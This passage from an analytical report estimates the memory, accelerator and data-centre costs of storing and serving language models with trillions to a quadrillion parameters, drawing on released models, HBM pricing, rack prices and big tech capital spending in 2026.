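At 16 bits per parameter, the table would take 200 GB, two and a half times the GPU's memory. The test was also somewhat pessimistic, because every lookup went over the slow link. A few phrases make up most of ordinary text, so a real service could keep their rows in HBM and put the rows for the rarest phrases on flash drives. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes putting the tables in a shared pool of memory connected through the CXL standard. But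 Cheng and colleagues did not run the speed test on a mixture of experts, where traffic between GPUs could interfere, or measure how much slower offloaded experts would have been.

Replacing some experts with a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters, while keeping the total at 26.7 billion, raised the MMLU score from 57.4 to 60.4 percent. Enlarging the table to 18.5 billion parameters lowered the loss further, from 1.622 to 1.610. The table seems to store mainly facts. Switching it off after training cut scores on factual tests to between 29 and 44 percent of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93 percent of theirs.

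However, a table cannot replace all the experts. In tests with models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, the models did best when the table held 20 to 25 percent of the inactive parameters. With about 60 percent in the table, a model still did as well as one with only experts, but above that share it got worse.

If the 60 percent held for the 30-trillion-parameter model, about 17 trillion parameters could move to ordinary memory, and the rest would fit in the HBM of 31 Rubin GPUs instead of 74. But the result comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and a sparsity of about 10x, and it may not hold at 3,000 times the size and three times the sparsity.

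## What released models and installed machines show

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The sizes of these models are public, so readers can check the storage formula against them.

| Model | Developer and year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Format | Weights | Hardware for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, 2024 | 0.405 trillion | 405 billion | BF16 | 810 GB | 16 H100s |
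| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | FP8 | about 1,000 GB | 16 H200s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | mostly FP4 | 805 to 865 GB | 4 GB300s |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | MXFP4 | 1,561 GB | 8 B300s |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba, 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | NVFP4 version | 1,450 GB | 8 B300s |
| Ergo | Amazon, 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | MXFP4 | about 580 GB | 4 GB300s |

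The last column gives the hardware Meta uses for Llama, a set-up that researchers tested for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and, for the other models, the smallest set-up that developers or makers of serving software suggest. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* lists 16 H200s or H20s for texts of up to 128,000 tokens. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) suggests eight B300s (the GB300 rack's GPU in an ordinary server) or eight AMD MI355Xs. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives four GB300s for Ergo's 4-bit version, eight GPUs for the 8-bit version and sixteen for the 16-bit version.

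Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same parameter counts as Kimi K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot improved it mainly by using more computation after pretraining, as The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports.

### Calculated and recommended numbers of accelerators

Qwen3.8 allows the most detailed check of the storage formula because vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* lists a GPU count for each format. The next table compares those counts with the formula's results at a usable share of 0.8.

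| Format | Weights | GPU | Calculated | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 4.9 TB | B300 (268 GB) | 23 | 24 |
| BF16 | 4.9 TB | H200 (141 GB) | 44 | 48 |
| FP8 | 2.5 TB | B300 | 12 | 16 |
| FP8 | 2.5 TB | H200 | 23 | 32 |
| NVFP4 | 1.45 TB | B300 | 7 | 8 |
| NVFP4 | 1.45 TB | H200 | 13 | 16 |

The formula always gives too few GPUs, by 4 to 28 percent of the recommended number. Part of the gap arises because GPUs come in servers of eight, and the rest comes from tensor parallelism. The number of GPUs sharing a layer must divide Qwen3.8's 64 attention heads evenly, so vLLM allows groups of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Twelve B300s have enough memory for the FP8 version, but twelve doesn't divide 64, so the operator needs sixteen.

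Because of these steps, a smaller model does not always need fewer GPUs. Red Hat AI offers a reduced version of Qwen3.8 with 1.14 TB of weights, a fifth less than the NVFP4 version. By the formula it would fit on six B300s, but vLLM still recommends eight.

Operators can also use older GPUs if they have enough of them. The cloud company Hyperstack served Kimi K3 on 32 H100s in four servers, although vLLM does not list the H100 for this model. The formula gives 25 H100s. Hyperstack used 64 H100s for the 8-bit version of Qwen3.8, where the formula gives about 40.

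Most recommendations for Kimi K3 go well beyond the minimum. vLLM lists two H200 servers, or 16 GPUs, while NVIDIA lists a set-up with 32. The developer, Moonshot AI, recommends at least 64 accelerators joined by fast links, eight times as many as the smallest B300 set-up, because linking more of them makes serving more efficient.

Speed is another reason to use more chips. NVIDIA reports more than 350 tokens per second per user for the FP8 version of Qwen3.8 on a GB300 rack. The rack's 72 GPUs can read 576 TB per second, so one pass through 2.5 TB of weights takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, which allows at most 230 passes per second. To exceed 350 tokens, the rack must have produced more than one token per pass or served so few users that each pass read only some of the experts.

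### How long loading takes

A copy of a model can't answer anything until its weights are loaded from disk onto the accelerators. Operators repeat this whenever they add copies to meet demand or restart one after a fault. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loading time for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on four GPUs of a GB300 rack, where each GPU receives 217 GB.

| Loading software | From disk | From server memory |
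|---|---|---|
| SafeTensors, the usual choice | 117 s | 67 s |
| InstantTensor | 73 s | 46 s |
| FlashBoot | 2.1 s, plus a disk read of about 60 s in the background | 2.1 s |

The link from server memory to each GPU could deliver 217 GB in 1.2 seconds. Ordinary loaders take much longer because they move the model in tens of thousands of pieces, at least one for each expert in each layer, and each piece adds a fixed overhead. In a test of transfers between GPUs, throughput reached 826 GB per second with pieces larger than 2 GB but only 47 GB per second with 1 MB pieces.

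FlashBoot avoids this by preparing the weights in advance as a single block in the layout the GPU needs. Each later start then needs only one large copy, which is 22 to 32 times faster when the weights are already in server memory. Zhu and colleagues also report gains of 35 to 56 times from disk, but that comparison includes disk-reading time only for the older loaders, because FlashBoot reads from disk while the rest of the software starts up. Starting from disk still takes about a minute.

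If a copy of the model is already running in the rack, new copies can load the weights from its GPUs. The existing method takes 10 to 110 seconds to set up communication before any weights move. FlashBoot gives each new GPU direct access to the memory of a GPU in the running copy in about 10 milliseconds. When eight new copies all read from the same source, they share its outgoing link and need 2.1 seconds. In a chain, where each copy passes data on as it arrives, all eight finish in 0.32 seconds. Zhu and colleagues estimate 87 seconds for eight copies with the existing method, but they calculated this by multiplying the time for one copy by eight.

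All these measurements come from one type of rack and one family of models, and copying between GPUs this way does not yet work over an ordinary network. Loading is only part of starting a service, and Hyperstack needed eleven minutes to bring Kimi K3 online on its H100s.

Loading time probably does not limit model size, because each server in the rack reads its own part of the model from its own disks. A 28-trillion-parameter model that filled a GB300 rack would put about 0.9 TB on each group of four GPUs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro puts about the same amount on each group, so the larger model should also load in about a minute.

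### Estimates for closed models

Outsiders have to infer the size of closed models from training compute, speed, prices and leaks.

Training compute gives an estimate through the rule that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If a developer uses r tokens per active parameter and C operations in total, then

active parameters = √(C ÷ 6r)

According to rumours, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 20,000 to 25,000 A100s, which Nesov converts to 2.1 × 10^25 operations. For the largest models of 2026, Nesov assumes 1.3 × 10^27 operations, based on a guess that a company trained on about 300 megawatts of chips for three months. The table shows the resulting total parameters, in trillions, for different designs. The dense row uses the Chinchilla rule, and the others use Nesov's ratios.

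| Assumed design | Tokens per active parameter | GPT-4 | Largest 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| 8x sparsity | 120 | 1.4 | 11 |
| 30x sparsity | 240 | 3.6 | 28 |

This explains most of the gap between the GPT-4 estimates that Xu and colleagues report, which range from 0.4 to 1.8 trillion parameters. The same training run is consistent with either a dense model near the bottom of that range or a sparse one near the top.

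Nesov estimates that the largest 2026 models, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, have 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active. This assumes 8x sparsity. If Anthropic used a sparsity close to that of the large Chinese models, the total would be nearly three times as high, so this estimate is no more certain than the earlier estimates for GPT-4.

A model's speed can rule out some sizes. Nesov calculates that a model with 7.2 trillion parameters, a plausible size for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, would need five servers in sequence, each with eight B200s, and could not exceed 44 tokens per second. If OpenAI served GPT-4.5 faster than that before it had enough large racks, the model was probably smaller. But a slow model may not be large. Moonshot sells a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro two to three times as fast as the standard one and, according to Metro Libre, equally capable. Amazon's Ergo produces more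 than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips and up to 2,200 with an additional chip for generating text, as Shivam (2026) reports in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

Prices don't reliably indicate active parameters either. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 and charges $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size. Ergo costs $3. If price were proportional to active parameters, Ergo would have 21 billion based on Kimi K3's price or 31 billion based on Kimi K3.1 Pro's, but it has 55 billion. Input prices give closer estimates of 35 and 52 billion. These errors arise even though the companies sell open models and face competition from anyone who downloads the weights. A company that is the only seller of its model has more freedom to set prices.

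Even with much better information, outsiders can be wrong by a factor of two. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 but before it released the weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* put the active parameters at 50 billion, which is the 2.8 trillion total multiplied by the share of experts in use, 16 out of 896. The dimensions listed on Hugging Face confirm that those experts have about 49 billion parameters, but another 55 billion are in parts that every token uses, such as the attention layers.

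### When the large-memory machines arrive

GB300 racks, with 20 TB of HBM each, have been on the market for about a year. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced them in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In the same week, AWS made its own Trainium3 chips generally available. Each chip has 144 GB of HBM, 1.5 times as much as the previous generation, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025).

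Nesov assumes that companies need about a year after a system's release to get enough units to run a large service. On that assumption, Rubin racks will be plentiful in 2027. Rubin Ultra in the much larger Kyber rack would have followed in 2028, but Kyber has reportedly been delayed to 2028, which would move this to about 2029. Until then, NVIDIA's largest rack would have around 20 TB of memory, less than the 31 TB in AMD's Helios, which is due in volume in 2027.

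Google is far ahead in this respect, with TPU7x pods already in use that each have 95 times as much HBM as a GB300 rack. Nesov expected companies to install gigawatts of these chips in 2026, some of them for Anthropic. He also expected Google to keep its advantage for models with tens of trillions of parameters until 2028, and the delay to Kyber would prolong that. However, communication across a pod is slower, which makes the advantage smaller than the 95-fold difference in memory.

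Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a Chinese system that engineers described in 2025, links 384 accelerators in one fast network. Xu and colleagues list 128 GB of memory for each accelerator, or 49 TB in total, more than twice as much as a GB300 rack has.

### Whether model size follows memory

Open models stayed near a trillion parameters for about a year, from Kimi K2 in July 2025 to models such as Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi 1T MoE)*, released in April 2026. A popular explanation is that developers sized them to fit eight-GPU servers and built larger models once rack-scale systems became available.

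The part about servers fits the numbers well. At a usable share of 0.8, eight H200s have room for 902 GB, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights fill about nine tenths of that. Eight B300s have room for 1,715 GB, and Kimi K3 fills 91 percent. Developers have a good commercial reason to stay within one server, since many customers own servers but not racks. But Kimi K2's weights take about 1,000 GB at 8 bits, which was too much for one server, and Moonshot released it anyway and told users to combine two.

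Released models do not fit the part about racks well. A GB300 rack can hold a model ten times the size of Kimi K3, but no developer has released an open model close to that size. CloudMatrix384 could hold 39 trillion parameters at 8 bits, although it is unclear how many of these machines Chinese developers could use. Amazon had been renting out GB300 racks for a year when it released Ergo with 1.1 trillion parameters. Moonshot tested Kimi K3 on H200s and chips from other vendors, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, so the company apparently did not need NVIDIA's racks to develop it. Larger memory per GPU is enough to explain why a model the size of Kimi K3 became convenient to serve in 2026.

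Limited training compute is a strong rival explanation. By the same rule as for GPT-4, training Kimi K2 took 3 × 10^24 operations and training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25. Both are less than the roughly 4 × 10^25 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and less than a hundredth of Nesov's guess for the largest closed models of 2026. A developer with that much compute can train a model with only a few tens of billions of active parameters. At a sparsity of around 30x, the model would have one to two trillion parameters in total, whatever the size of the server.

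The two explanations make different predictions about sparsity. Nesov argues that Chinese developers, being short of compute, fill whatever memory they have with inactive experts, because these improve a model without adding much computation. If memory had been the limit, sparsity should have risen when GPUs with more memory became available. It fell slightly instead:

| Model | Active parameters | Sparsity |
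|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 31x |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33x |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 27x |
| Qwen3.8 | 95 billion | 25x |
| Ergo | 55 billion | 20x |

From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, active parameters grew by a factor of 3.3 and total parameters by a factor of 2.8. The company seems to have used more compute to build a bigger version of the same kind of model. Five models are a small sample, and developers may have stopped adding experts because more experts would have slowed training, as happened in Amazon's cluster experiments, but in that case too, memory would not have been the limit.

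Developers could also improve their models without making them larger. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* relays an explanation from Moonshot's technical report that open developers had been concentrating on reinforcement learning while model size barely changed. Better training methods can also make up for a smaller size. Amazon measured a loss of 0.1559 per byte for Ergo on code it had not trained on, and 0.1564 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has two and a half times as many parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat Ergo on three coding benchmarks, including DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

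Memory is more likely to have limited closed models, because their developers have far larger training budgets. Nesov estimates that the best model a leading company could have trained with its 2024 compute would have had 4.2 trillion parameters, while the servers of the time could run only about 1.3 trillion at a good speed. Testing this would require the real sizes of that year's models. Outside estimates often can't replace them, because some already assume that developers chose sizes to suit their hardware. Nesov's guess of 3 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Opus 4, for example, assumes that Anthropic chose a size that its Trainium2 racks could serve efficiently.

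## What memory, accelerators and racks cost

At 2026 prices, the HBM needed to store a ten-trillion-parameter model costs about $94,000, and a Vera Rubin rack to run it on costs about $7.8 million. Both figures come from press reports of contracts and analysts' estimates, because memory makers and NVIDIA negotiate prices privately with their large customers.

### The price of HBM

Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, relays a Korea Economic Daily report that a 36 GB stack of HBM4 costs about $600 in 2026 and may cost $1,300 in 2027, or about $17 per GB rising to $36. Hart puts the increase at 121 percent. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) attributes the same percentage to the market research firm TrendForce, but as a forecast for the average price of all HBM. A 121 percent increase on $600 gives $1,326, so someone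 may have derived the $1,300 price by applying the average increase to a single product.

That would be a mistake, because the average also rises when buyers switch to newer, more expensive generations. The result is still plausible. According to ITHome's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026), TrendForce puts HBM4 at $2.05 per gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) in 2026 and $3 to $5.50 in 2027. At those prices, a 36 GB stack would go from $590 to between $860 and $1,580.

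Other estimates vary widely. Money Today (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's forecast. *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) gives TrendForce's average and the prices under discussion in October. *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026) reports what the investment bank Cantor heard at a trade show in August. The table converts all these figures to dollars per GB.

| Estimate | 2026 | 2027 |
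|---|---|---|
| Korea Economic Daily, HBM4 | 17 | 36 |
| TrendForce, HBM4 | 16 | 24–44 |
| TrendForce, all HBM | 14 | 31 |
| Goldman Sachs, all HBM | 12 | 17 |
| Samsung's HBM4, October negotiations | | 32 to almost 40 |
| SK hynix's HBM4, October negotiations (some orders) | | about 25 |
| SK hynix's HBM4, Cantor | | 32 for NVIDIA, 36 for Broadcom, 40 for AMD |

Goldman Sachs's forecast is the outlier, and it dates from August, before the final negotiations. The two figures for SK hynix also disagree, perhaps because they cover different orders. SK hynix's finance chief said on 28 October that the company had settled 2027 volumes and prices with its main customers, according to 이 (2026), in *[컨콜] SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 협상 끝냈다…일반 D램과 수익성 격차 축소*. The prices remain confidential. A 2027 price of $25 to $40 per GB fits most of the evidence, and $36 is towards the upper end.

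### The price of accelerators and racks

Morgan Stanley estimates that NVIDIA charges the largest cloud companies $55,000 per Rubin GPU, according to Tom's Hardware. Another Tom's Hardware article gives prices from an unnamed industry source.

| Rack | Morgan Stanley | Industry source |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | | $2.8–3.4 million |
| GB300 NVL72 | about $4 million | $6–6.5 million |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | about $7.8 million | $5–7 million |

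The two sources disagree most about the GB300. Configurations differ, and some quotes leave out a proper warranty. The industry source also says a Vera Rubin rack comes with about $1 million of flash storage. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin rack is in full production, so firmer prices may emerge soon. TrendForce (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that NVIDIA plans to raise server prices by more than 15 percent in early 2027, which would bring a price of $7.8 million to about $9 million.

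Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million consists of about $4 million for the GPUs, $180,000 for the CPUs, $2 million for memory and $1.7 million for everything else, such as switches, cooling and power supplies. It is unclear which of these amounts includes the HBM. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, counts it in the $2 million, while Tom's Hardware mentions only DRAM (the type of memory chip that includes HBM) and flash. NVIDIA mounts the HBM on the GPU package, so the GPU price could well include it.

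A rack also needs installation, electricity and a building. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* estimates that a rack costs about $5.7 million once it is running in an existing data centre, plus $240,000 to $410,000 a year to operate. That $5.7 million is less than Morgan Stanley's price for a Vera Rubin rack alone, so it presumably refers to an earlier model. Wing VC also reports that Rubin-generation racks draw around 250 kilowatts. If we assume a round figure of $12 million per megawatt to build a data centre, each rack's share is $3 million. A Vera Rubin rack and its share of the building then cost about $10.8 million, excluding the network that connects it to other racks.

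### The bill for one copy

At 4.5 bits per parameter, ten trillion parameters take 5.6 TB and a quadrillion take 563 TB. In the rows for bare HBM, every byte is assumed to hold weights, and the other rows use a usable share of 0.8.

| What the buyer pays for | Price per GB of HBM | 10 trillion parameters | 1,000 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare HBM at $600 per stack | $17 | $94,000 | $9.4 million |
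| Bare HBM at $1,300 per stack | $36 | $203,000 | $20 million |
| Rubin GPUs | $191 | $1.4 million (25 GPUs) | $134 million (2,442 GPUs) |
| Vera Rubin racks | $376 | $7.8 million (1 rack) | $265 million (34 racks) |
| Racks and data centre | $521 | $10.8 million | $367 million |

The 34 racks would cost $170 million at the industry source's lowest quote and $238 million at its highest. The ten-trillion-parameter model uses about a third of its rack's usable memory, so the operator can use the rest for conversations.

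Older racks cost less per parameter stored. A quadrillion parameters need 53 GB200 racks, which cost about $164 million at $3.1 million each. If every byte of HBM were usable, 42 racks would be enough, at $130 million. A GB200 rack costs about $230 per GB of HBM, compared with $376 for the newer Rubin rack. But Rubin reads its memory 2.4 times as fast, so the two cost nearly the same per TB per second of bandwidth, at $5,400 for GB200 and $5,600 for Rubin. Rubin buyers are mostly paying for speed, which they don't need if they only want to store a model.

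### Why a rack costs so much more than its memory

The 288 GB of HBM on a Rubin GPU costs about $4,800 at 2026 prices, or 9 percent of the GPU's estimated price. The other $50,000 pays for the processor, the packaging that joins it to the memory, and NVIDIA's research and profit. The rack also includes CPUs, ordinary memory, storage, switches and cooling, so HBM makes up only 4 percent of the rack's price.

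This limits how much HBM prices matter. An increase from $600 to $1,300 per stack adds $5,600 to the cost of a Rubin GPU and about $400,000, or 5 percent, to the cost of a rack. The price increase that NVIDIA reportedly plans would add almost $1.2 million per rack. More expensive ordinary memory and higher profits could together explain the difference. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) points out that high memory costs give NVIDIA and its competitors a better justification for raising prices.

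The next generation may be similar. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* estimates that the HBM in a rack costs about $1.5 million, or 7 percent of the price. At $40 per GB, $1.5 million buys 37 TB, about a quarter of the 144 TB that NVIDIA first announced. The estimate therefore seems to be based on a much smaller memory, and its $21 million price should not be used for a 144 TB rack.

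HBM itself also sells for well above what it costs to make. In February 2026, when Samsung was reportedly asking about $700 per HBM4 stack, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated an operating margin of 50 to 60 percent, according to Parameter. That implies a cost of $280 to $350 per stack, or $8 to $10 per GB. Two other sources support this range. An industry presentation from Future of Memory and Storage (2025) put the cost of HBM4 per bit at about four times that of ordinary memory. S&P Global (2026) gives Samsung's 2025 revenue from ordinary memory as $0.36, presumably per gigabit, or $2.90 per GB. Four times $2.90 is about $12 per GB, which should be somewhat too high because revenue includes profit.

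At $9 per GB, the HBM for a quadrillion parameters would cost about $5 million to make, a quarter of the 2027 bill of $20 million. The difference reflects how much buyers will pay during a shortage and could disappear without any improvement in technology.

### From one copy to a service

The cost of one copy counts only the memory for the weights, but serving users also takes memory for each conversation's KV cache. Suppose the ten-trillion-parameter model needs 29 KB of KV cache per token, as Kimi K3 does, and each conversation is 100,000 tokens long. The weights leave 11 TB of usable memory in a Vera Rubin rack, enough for about 3,800 conversations at 2.9 GB each. A million simultaneous conversations would need 265 racks, which would cost $2.1 billion, or $2.9 billion with the buildings.

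The caches alone would fill 175 of these racks. The other 90 are needed only because every rack holds its own copy of the weights. If several racks shared a copy, the operator could do without some of those 90, but data would have to travel over the slower links between racks. Shortening each conversation to 10,000 tokens would save many more racks, since 27 would then have enough memory, although the processors might become the limit.

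If half of the HBM holds caches, as in Nesov's calculation of model sizes, a quadrillion-parameter model takes up 55 racks instead of 34. The 55 racks cost about $430 million. Reading half of a rack's memory takes 7.5 milliseconds, so a pass through all 55 racks takes 420 milliseconds. With three tokens per pass, each user gets about 7 tokens per second.

### Why memory is scarce

The same factories make HBM and ordinary DRAM on silicon discs called wafers. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory price service, estimates what share of the three largest makers' wafers goes to HBM and what share of total memory output those wafers produce.

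| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of wafers | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM's share of bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Ordinary bits given up per bit of HBM | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The last row is calculated from the other two. In 2026, HBM accounts for 22 percent of the wafers and 9 percent of the bits, or 0.41 percent of the bits per percent of the wafers. Ordinary memory accounts for 78 percent of the wafers and 91 percent of the bits, or 1.17 percent of the bits per percent of the wafers, which is 2.9 times as much. The true ratio may be slightly lower, because the wafer shares are for the end of each year, when HBM production is highest. Much of the gap comes from vertical channels taking up area in each HBM die, and dies lost during stacking probably account for most of the rest.

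A memory maker therefore has to charge almost three times as much per bit for HBM to earn the same from a wafer. HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, used to cost four to five times as much as server memory, according to TrendForce (2025). Then demand from data centres drove up the price of ordinary memory. TrendForce reports that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025 and expects a further rise of about 270 percent in 2026, which would make them six times as high as in mid-2025. HBM prices rose more slowly because HBM contracts usually run for longer. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that by June 2026 HBM was selling at close to the same price as ordinary memory. Ordinary memory had become the more profitable use of a wafer, so suppliers could demand much more for HBM in 2027.

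The shortage also weakens one argument for offloading, because ordinary memory chips are no longer much cheaper than HBM. Ordinary memory is still attractive because it can be bought without a $55,000 GPU. Flash is much cheaper than either kind of memory. HeadTopics' *HBM 가격 급등, 낸드플래시 하락세...메모리 반도체 양극화 심화* (2026) gives a price of $13.79 for 64 GB of flash in late November, or 22 cents per GB. At that price, the raw flash to store a quadrillion parameters would cost about $120,000. A finished drive costs more, and ordinary drives are far too slow to generate text for a busy service.

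Because HBM is scarce, NVIDIA may put less of it on Rubin Ultra. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that several cloud companies are considering similar changes to their own chips. According to 박, Cantor's contacts said that NVIDIA preferred eight-layer stacks because they would let it keep shipping about 15 million GPUs. Shorter stacks cost more per gigabit because each needs its own base die. UDN's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026) puts the premium at 10 to 20 percent.

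The larger cost for big models comes from needing more GPUs. A quadrillion parameters would take 2,442 GPUs with 288 GB each, or 3,663 with 192 GB each. At $55,000 per GPU, using the 192 GB version would raise the total from $134 million to $201 million.

TrendForce also estimates that memory will make up 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. These shares are hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's estimate that memory is a quarter of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack. Cloud companies also buy storage systems and ordinary servers, which raise memory's share because they contain more memory relative to their price. But capital expenditure also includes buildings, which lower that share, so 68 percent looks too high.

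### How long the shortage may last

Suppliers have already committed most of their HBM for 2027. According to Hart, Micron has sold all of its 2026 output and has agreements for most of 2027's. Cantor's contacts said the whole industry's 2027 supply was sold out. SK hynix's long-term contracts include deposits, which make it harder for customers to back out. TrendForce reports that some contracts signed since the second quarter of 2026 also cap further price increases.

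TrendForce expects the DRAM shortage to last through 2027, with new factories making a real difference only from 2028. The combined supply of server memory and HBM should grow by 27 percent in 2027, mostly from better manufacturing processes and from factories that increase output in the second half of the year. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the firm's forecast that ordinary memory prices will rise by 5–10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, slowing to 0–5 percent in the last. The increases over the four quarters add up to 8–31 percent. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

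Forecasts in this market have a poor record. The 2025 presentation from Future of Memory and Storage raised the possibility of an oversupply in late 2026 and warned that HBM gross margins could fall to 40 percent or lower. Instead, there was a severe shortage. S&P Global reports that in January 2026 analysts expected Samsung's revenue per bit of ordinary memory to rise 116 percent that year. By November, TrendForce put industry-wide DRAM revenue growth at 345 percent, far more than a doubling of prices could explain.

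A later glut is still a serious possibility, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists it among the risks of the current boom. Memory makers have the money and the incentive to build more factories. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. Factories take years to finish, so many of them may start producing just as demand slows. Flash prices have already fallen 35 percent since mid-August, and Chinese cloud companies have started cutting their server memory orders, although North American buyers have made up the difference.

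Even a severe memory glut would not make racks cheap by itself. If HBM fell from $36 per GB to its production cost of about $9, the HBM in a Vera Rubin rack would cost $560,000 less, or 7 percent of the rack's current price. Cheaper ordinary memory would save more, but for the rack's price to fall a lot, NVIDIA would also have to accept lower prices for its GPUs.

### The long-run trend

For about half a century, the price of DRAM fell roughly tenfold every five years. Since about 2010 it has fallen more slowly, closer to tenfold every 14 years. At that rate, a sixfold fall takes 11 years, so the increase since mid-2025 has cancelled about a decade of falling server memory prices.

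How fast memory prices fall affects how soon much larger models become affordable. From $36 per GB in 2027, the price of HBM would fall to $9 in about 2030 at the old rate but only in about 2035 at the newer one. A glut could bring it to $9 sooner, because HBM already costs roughly that much to make. A price much below that would require cheaper manufacturing, and current prices are little help in predicting how soon that will happen.

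## What company budgets and market values can bear

The racks and buildings needed to store a quadrillion parameters cost about $367 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, now spends that much on equipment and buildings every 16 hours, so a large company can easily afford to store such a model. Training costs far more because the computation for a dense model grows with the square of its size. At 100 trillion parameters, the hardware for a 100-day training run would cost about $3 trillion, not far below NVIDIA's market value.

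### What the companies earn and spend

Revenue is the money customers pay a company. Operating cash flow is what remains after the company pays running costs such as wages and electricity. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets such as data centres. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares. Market capitalisation, or market value, is the share price times the number of shares.

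From July to September 2026, Alphabet had an operating cash flow of $42.3 billion and capital expenditure of $51.4 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), so its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Its shares, of which there are about 12.3 billion, closed at $283.82 on 29 October, giving it a market value of $3.5 trillion, more than 80 times the quarter's operating cash flow.

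The table gives figures for the latest quarter in billions of dollars. Amazon's and Meta's come from their own published results (Amazon, 2026; Meta, 2026). Alphabet's revenue comes from Gerut (2026), *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Microsoft's figures come from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, and NVIDIA's come from aktiencheck.de's *NVIDIA* (2026).

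| Company | Revenue | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 201.9 | 77.3 | −42.4 (over 12 months) | 220 |
| Alphabet | 127.6 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 92.3 | 45.2 | 18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 64.6 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| NVIDIA | 115.8 | 4.4 | 43.8 | |

NVIDIA needs little capital expenditure because other companies manufacture its chips. The other four are among its customers and plan to spend about $730 billion in total in 2026. They spent $410 billion in 2025 (Mint, *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*, 2026). Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's $220 billion, for example, includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026).

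Borrowing covers part of the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America estimates, according to the same article, that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. Cash from their operations would cover 86 percent of that, leaving a shortfall of $163 billion. Alphabet also has $265 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover shortfalls the size of its last one for seven years, although it expects to spend much more in 2027.

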